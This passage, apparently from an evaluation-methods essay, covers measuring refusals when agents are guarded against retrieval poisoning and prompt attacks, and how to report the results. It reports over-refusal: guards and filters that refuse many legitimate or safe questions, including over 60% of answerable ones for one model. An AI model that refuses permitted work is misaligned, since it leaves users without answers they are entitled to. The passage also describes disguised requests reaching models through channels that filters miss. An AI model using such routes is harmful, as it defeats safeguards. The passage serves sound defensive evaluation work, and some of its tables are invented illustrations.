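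The instruction to reply with only a letter reduced Llama's refusals more than the options themselves did. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple choice, kept the options, and varied the instructions. The probability that a reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of Llama's refusals, was about 0.5 without the letter-only instruction and about 0.05 with it. The effect was the same for three different wordings, and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

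That measure has a weakness because the researchers identified Llama's refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". They report that 99.5% of these refusals began with "I", but that figure can't show how many refusals with other wordings they missed. The contrast between the formats is much too large for missed refusals to explain, at least for these two small models.

The refusals in this experiment concern harm, and the result may not hold for refusals due to lack of evidence. In *MisleadQA*, models often abstained when abstaining was one of the lettered answer choices. Without that choice, a guard that would make an agent refuse half its questions might appear to have no effect on refusals.

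Listing "abstain" as an answer option may also encourage refusals. GRAB-RAG's answer form included it even under the policy that gave no advice about refusing, and the form may have caused some of the many refusals under that policy. The developer should therefore use the same form at every guard level, including the neutral one, and ask some of the questions in open-ended form to see how much the format matters.

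### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

Many agents have a separate filter that reads the user's request and can block it before the model sees it. The user gets a refusal either way, so a study that counts only total refusals can attribute the model's refusals to the filter, or the filter's to the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues separated the two by searching for the filter's exact refusal message, then using a judge to identify the model's own refusals. The match had to be exact because models refuse in words similar to the filter's.

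One study tested a single text filter in front of two models, using 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and method of disguising the request. The filter's share of refusals is the number of requests it blocked divided by the total number of refusals.

| What the filter could read | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
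| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first case, the request reached the model through a channel that the filter doesn't cover. The last case can't happen in a real system, because only the evaluator knows what the disguised request originally said. Some evaluation software still gives the defence that text because it stores only one version of each prompt. In one test of another defence, the apparent benefit fell from 63 percentage points to an insignificant 3 when the defence received what the attacker had actually sent instead of the original text.

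The share describes where the refusals came from, and it can be high for a filter that changes almost nothing, so measuring the filter's effect requires a run without it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues put another filter, which covers both channels, in front of two models and sent requests through the channel that text filters miss. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the filter blocked 99 of 100 requests, but only 6% of attacks succeeded without it because the model refused most of them unaided. On Pixtral-12B, the same filter cut attack success from 60% to 2%.

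A guarded prompt works through the model and has no fixed refusal message, so the only way to measure its effect is to compare it with a run without the guard. If the agent also has a filter, the developer should record what the filter blocks at every guard level. When Pfister and colleagues counted false refusals in the password game, they similarly left out prompts that the same model refused with no defence, because those refusals came from the model's training.

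### Guards that react to appearances

A guard may also refuse because a text resembles an attack, regardless of what the text says. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of this in models trained to resist injected instructions and in separate filters, but they did not test guarded prompts.

In the models' training data, the attack often came late in the input. To test whether the models had learned to distrust text because it came late, the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 5%. The version without this training refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. The size of the effect depended on the model, the training method and the exam,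 but the trained models refused the second question more often in every combination.

The other test concerned trigger words, which are common in attacks but can be harmless. Li and colleagues compared refusal rates on ordinary safe prompts and on 113 safe prompts that contained trigger words. For two filters, the rate was 40 to 49 percentage points higher on the prompts with trigger words. For the trained models, it rose by at most 15.9 points, and for one of them it fell slightly.

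Those two groups contain different prompts, so the gap could have other causes. The researchers also removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts and retested the filters, which is a much better comparison.

| Filter | Ordinary safe prompts refused | Prompts with trigger words refused | Same prompts without the words refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
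| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |

The words account for about three quarters of the 40-point gap for ProtectAIv2, but only about a fifth of the 49-point gap for LakeraGuard, where something else about the prompts must explain the rest. Comparing different sets of questions would have greatly overstated how much the words mattered to LakeraGuard.

A guarded prompt could have similar weaknesses, especially if it describes what an attack looks like. An agent told to distrust "corrections" may reject a page where the Eiffel Tower's staff correct a misprinted date to 1889. The small study can test for this by placing true documents that use the forger's vocabulary in the same positions as the forgeries. It should also use only one question per conversation, so that an effect of question order isn't mistaken for an effect of the guard.

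The guard's effect also depends on the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried 11 defences on six open models and found that refusals of both safe and unsafe requests depended on the pairing of defence and model. PriorityGoal, which steers the model through its instructions, lowered the share of unsafe requests that DeepSeek-V2-Lite accepted from 18.1% to 7.5%, the best result of any defence on that model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share from 7.5% to 25.6%. A developer who moves a guarded prompt to a new model therefore has to check the order of the guard levels again, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

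## How should the results be reported?

A good report lets readers calculate the rates they care about and see what harm the guard does when nobody is attacking. It should include at least a table with one row for each guard level in each condition. In the table below, the attacked rows come from the earlier example of 1,000 questions, and the clean rows and planted answers are newly invented.

| Guard | Condition | Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Answered accuracy | Planted answers | False refusals |
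|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attacked | 1,000 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 32.0% | – |
| Mild | Attacked | 1,000 | 59.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% | 67.8% | 21.0% | – |
| Strict | Attacked | 1,000 | 33.0% | 56.0% | 11.0% | 75.0% | 8.0% | – |
| None | Clean | 1,000 | 85.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 85.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Mild | Clean | 1,000 | 84.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| Strict | Clean | 1,000 | 64.0% | 29.0% | 7.0% | 90.1% | 0.4% | 29.0% |

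Every percentage except answered accuracy is a share of all questions, and the wrong answers include planted ones. The last column is empty for attacked questions because benchmarks differ on whether refusing them counts as a mistake. In the clean rows, it matches the refusal column because every question in this test is answerable. The two columns would differ if the test included questions that the model should refuse.

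The clean rows show that the strict guard raises refusals by 28 percentage points even without an attack, which is half the 56-point rise under attack. They also give a baseline for planted answers. Even without an attack, an agent can mistakenly say that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, and a study without clean rows would attribute that mistake to the attack. He checked for this in the experiment on building regulations and found no such errors in 450 responses from an unpoisoned index.

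None of the defences that He reviewed came with a refusal rate next to its attack success rate. Kassianik and colleagues report both in their study of security agents, and the refusals change how the success rates should be read. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on the hacking puzzles because it refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 65.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4%, but Terra refused 39 attempts and DeepSeek refused none. By calculation, Terra solved 77 of the 78 attempts it didn't refuse. Its lower score came almost entirely from refusals, but this doesn't prove Terra is the better hacker, because it might have failed the puzzles it refused.

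### What the table leaves out

A transition table shows what happened to individual questions. This one uses the version of the example in which the mild guard also changes answers.

| Without the guard | Correct with mild guard | Refused with mild guard | Wrong with mild guard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 530 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Wrong | 60 | 70 | 270 | 400 |
| Total | 590 | 130 | 280 | 1,000 |

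The results table contains only the bottom row. A study with several guard levels needs one transition table for each pair of neighbouring levels, and another set for the clean condition.

Should-refuse questions need their own rows, which list proper and missed refusals instead of correct and wrong answers. Pooling them with answerable questions makes the result depend on the proportion of each, as the earlier example with 100 and 600 added questions showed.

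An overall refusal rate can also hide differences between subgroups. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, counts a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and gives no useful information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the open-ended questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The counts are small, with 16 refusals in 3,600 responses, but 14 of the 16 were in these two languages.

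### One score or several

A combined score can look good for an agent that refuses far too much. One such score is the F1 for detecting questions the agent should refuse, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that were proper) and recall (the share of questions it should refuse that it did refuse). About two thirds of the single-document questions that Muhamed and colleagues wrote call for refusal, so an agent that refused every question would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 67% and an F1 of 0.80.

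GPT-4o falsely refused more than 60% of the answerable questions on this test. Its results imply an F1 of at most about 0.85, barely above the score of the agent that always refuses. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the model's high F1 to extreme caution, which they could see because they also calculated the two error rates separately.

A single score is still useful because a developer has to choose one prompt to deploy and a leaderboard has to rank systems. Choosing the score before the experiment also stops researchers from picking whichever metric makes their guard look best.

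Overall accuracy, unlike answered accuracy, puts systems that answer different shares of the questions on the same denominator. But it also sets the error penalty λ to 0, so a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal. That is an odd choice for a question such as the minimum width of an escape stair, where a wrong answer could put people in danger. A single score is useful for a deployment decision only if the report states λ and, where it combines attacked and clean questions, the share of attacked questions it assumes.

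The next table shows why both are needed. It gives the score per 100 questions, assuming attackers target 10% of them. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses λ points.

| λ | No guard | Mild guard | Strict guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 60.9 |
| 1 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 32.7 | 40.7 | 38.7 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 13.5 | 23.9 |

Each guard level scores highest for some value of λ. When λ is 3, the strict guard beats the mild one only if attackers target more than one question in six. When λ is 1, the mild guard scores higher in both conditions, so it beats the strict one however common attacks are. A developer who can't settle on one λ can publish the whole table.

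### How certain are the numbers?

Every rate needs an interval, and so does any difference between guard levels. If both levels were tested on the same questions, the interval for the difference should be paired, meaning it uses the questions whose outcomes changed between levels.

In the example, the mild guard lowers overall accuracy by one point under attack. Treating the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions gives a 95% interval from −5.3 to +3.3 points. The paired interval depends on the transitions, which the results table doesn't show. If the guard turned 10 correct answers into refusals and gained none, the interval is −1.6 to −0.4, so the loss is probably real. If it gained 60 correct answers and lost 70, as in the transition table above, the interval is −3.2 to +1.2, so the guard may not have harmed accuracy.

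Answered accuracy becomes less certain as the agent refuses more, because it is based on fewer responses. The strict guard's 75% comes from 440 answers and has an interval of about 71% to 79%. With only 100 questions, it would come from 44 answers, and the interval would run from about 61% to 85%, almost low enough to include the unguarded agent's 60%. He's most flattering figure for the combined retrieval and generation layers, an answered accuracy of 0.840, is based on just 50 of 216 responses.

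In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) recommends several runs per question and warns that responses can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choices of words. In He's experiment, restarting the system between batches changed the outcome on 8 of 72 questions. A paired test on the 72 questions could detect a difference as small as five, so He ran each control in the same batch as the attack it was compared with.

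Three runs of the same question are not three independent questions, however. One remedy is to resample by question:

1. Draw 72 questions at random from the original 72, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the runs of each question drawn, under every guard level.
3. Recalculate the rates and the differences between guard levels.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

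Answered accuracy has to be calculated from new counts of both answers and correct answers in each resample. Related questions should also be resampled together. Some of He's 150 questions relied on the same provision of the regulations, so He grouped the questions into 125 units and resampled the units.

An alternative is to analyse the results with a statistical model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement from the US standards institute NIST, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can misstate uncertainty. The accompanying report uses mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of each question and the performance of each system. Using simulated data and results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST shows that mixed models can estimate accuracy correctly and quantify uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression.

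Resampling fails when the attack never succeeds, because every resample then also contains zero successes and the interval runs from 0 to 0. He's combined retrieval and generation layers produced this result, with no successful attacks in 216 responses. Suppose the true success rate is p and the n responses are independent. The chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. This bound is close to 3/n, or about 1.4% for 216 responses.

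But He asked 72 questions three times each. If all three runs of a question always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4.2%. This cautious bound holds however closely the runs agree. If the correlation between runs were a moderate 0.5, the 216 responses would be equivalent to about 108 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2.8%.

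The zero is even weaker evidence about the answers the system gave. The system refused 166 of the 216 questions, so the zero comes from only 50 answers. Even if those 50 were independent, up to about 6% of such answers could contain the value the attack tried to plant. All of these bounds apply only to similar questions and the same kind of attack.

### Which claims the numbers support

Each measure supports a fairly narrow claim.

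| Measure | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | How often users get the right answer | How often they get a wrong one |
| Wrong-answer rate | How often users get a wrong answer | Whether the refusals were well chosen |
| Planted answers | How often the attacker gets the intended answer | Whether the agent noticed the attack |
| Answered accuracy | How far to trust an answer once the agent gives one | Whether the guard improved any answers |
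| False refusals on clean questions | What the guard costs when nobody attacks | How it treats honest documents that resemble attacks |
| Wrong answers that became correct | Whether the guard improved some answers | Whether it spoiled more than it improved |

The wrong-answer rate is particularly easy to overrate. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can lower it by withholding answers at random, without making better decisions.

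Many misleading claims give a correct number but omit another that would change its meaning. In the example, "The strict prompt raised accuracy from 60% to 75%" is true of accuracy on answered questions. A fair version would be: "Under attack, the strict prompt cut correct answers from 60% to 33% of all questions and wrong answers from 40% to 11%. The agent answered 44% of the questions and got 75% of those right. Without an attack, refusals rose from 1% to 29%."

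A more honest description of the results for He's combined layers would be: "In three runs of 72 attacked questions, no response gave the attacker's value, so the true rate is probably below about 4%. The system refused 77% of the time, answered correctly 19% and gave other wrong answers 4%. Without the defence, it answered correctly 42% of the time." "Attack success fell to zero" would also be accurate, but it omits the refusals and so suggests that the system resists forgeries.

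The results table does not support a third claim, "the guard taught the agent to recognise forged documents". The example supports only this statement: "The strict guard made the agent refuse 56% of questions when a forged document was present and 29% of the same questions when it was absent. We did not test whether a true document that contradicted the others would have the same effect."

### Reporting standards and what to publish

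Most current guidance on reporting is general and barely covers refusal as a defence. The International Network asks evaluators to report uncertainty, keep full logs, check automated judges against people and read transcripts for subtle refusals. But it defines refusals as a result of safeguards, leaves refusal testing out of its scope and doesn't ask for a published refusal rate. It suggests that evaluators may need to change the prompt to reduce refusals when they want to find the limit of a model's ability. That makes sense for measuring ability, but it would remove the effect that a study of guarded prompts is meant to measure.

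NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, though the announcement doesn't mention refusals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and procedures.

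Some fields have their own reporting checklists. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends TRIPOD-LLM for medical studies. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses that standard to assess what developers have disclosed.

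He's thesis contains the clearest request for refusal rates, though a thesis isn't a reporting standard. It recommends that researchers "report the composition of a zero" by publishing the refusal rate, overall accuracy and loss of clean accuracy with every attack success rate. It also recommends stating whether a defence judged a document's content or only excluded its source.

A study of guarded prompts should publish at least the following, in addition to its results tables:

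- **Prompts.** The exact text of every guard level, including the unguarded prompt and every alternative wording. The report should also say whether the researchers improved the wording using the same questions that appear in the results. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such testing.
- **Refusal rule.** The full rule, with its treatment of hedged, partial and empty replies.
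- **Judge.** The model's version, settings and prompt, and its agreement with people at each guard level. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting automated judges, also asks for the date of access, and notes that some studies name only "ChatGPT".
- **Agent.** The model version, provider, dates, sampling settings, reasoning effort and any separate filter.
- **Exclusions and failed calls.** The number at each guard level, with reasons, so that every planned response has a place in the count.
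- **Individual outcomes.** One line per question, run, guard level and condition, from which readers can build the transition tables and paired intervals themselves.

The test of self-rated confidence by He is a simple example of accounting for every response. Of 450 clean responses, 12 were refusals, 11 had an unreadable confidence rating and 427 entered the analysis.

The refusal rule and the judge deserve special care because a faulty judge can count answers as refusals, and a reader who sees only the refusal rate would blame the models. *Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts* (2026) describes a different benchmark also called RefusalBench. One of its judges labelled 58.1% of the replies it saw as non-responsive, compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for two other judges on the same replies. The researchers read the affected replies, found long technical answers,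 and stopped counting "non-responsive" as a refusal in that analysis.

Judges can also decline to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how judges react to rewording, found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test while another declined none. Software that records these refusals as formatting errors hides the problem, and dropping them can bias the result, because a judge may decline some kinds of reply more often than others.

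*JudgeSense* gives worst-case bounds alongside its estimates. Suppose a judge grades 400 of the strict guard's 440 answers, marking 300 correct and 100 wrong, and declines the other 40. Dropping the 40 gives an answered accuracy of 75%. That figure would be 68% if all 40 were wrong and 77% if all were right. If the judge instead declined 200 answers and marked 180 of the remaining 240 correct, the estimate would still be 75%, but the bounds would be 41% and 86%.
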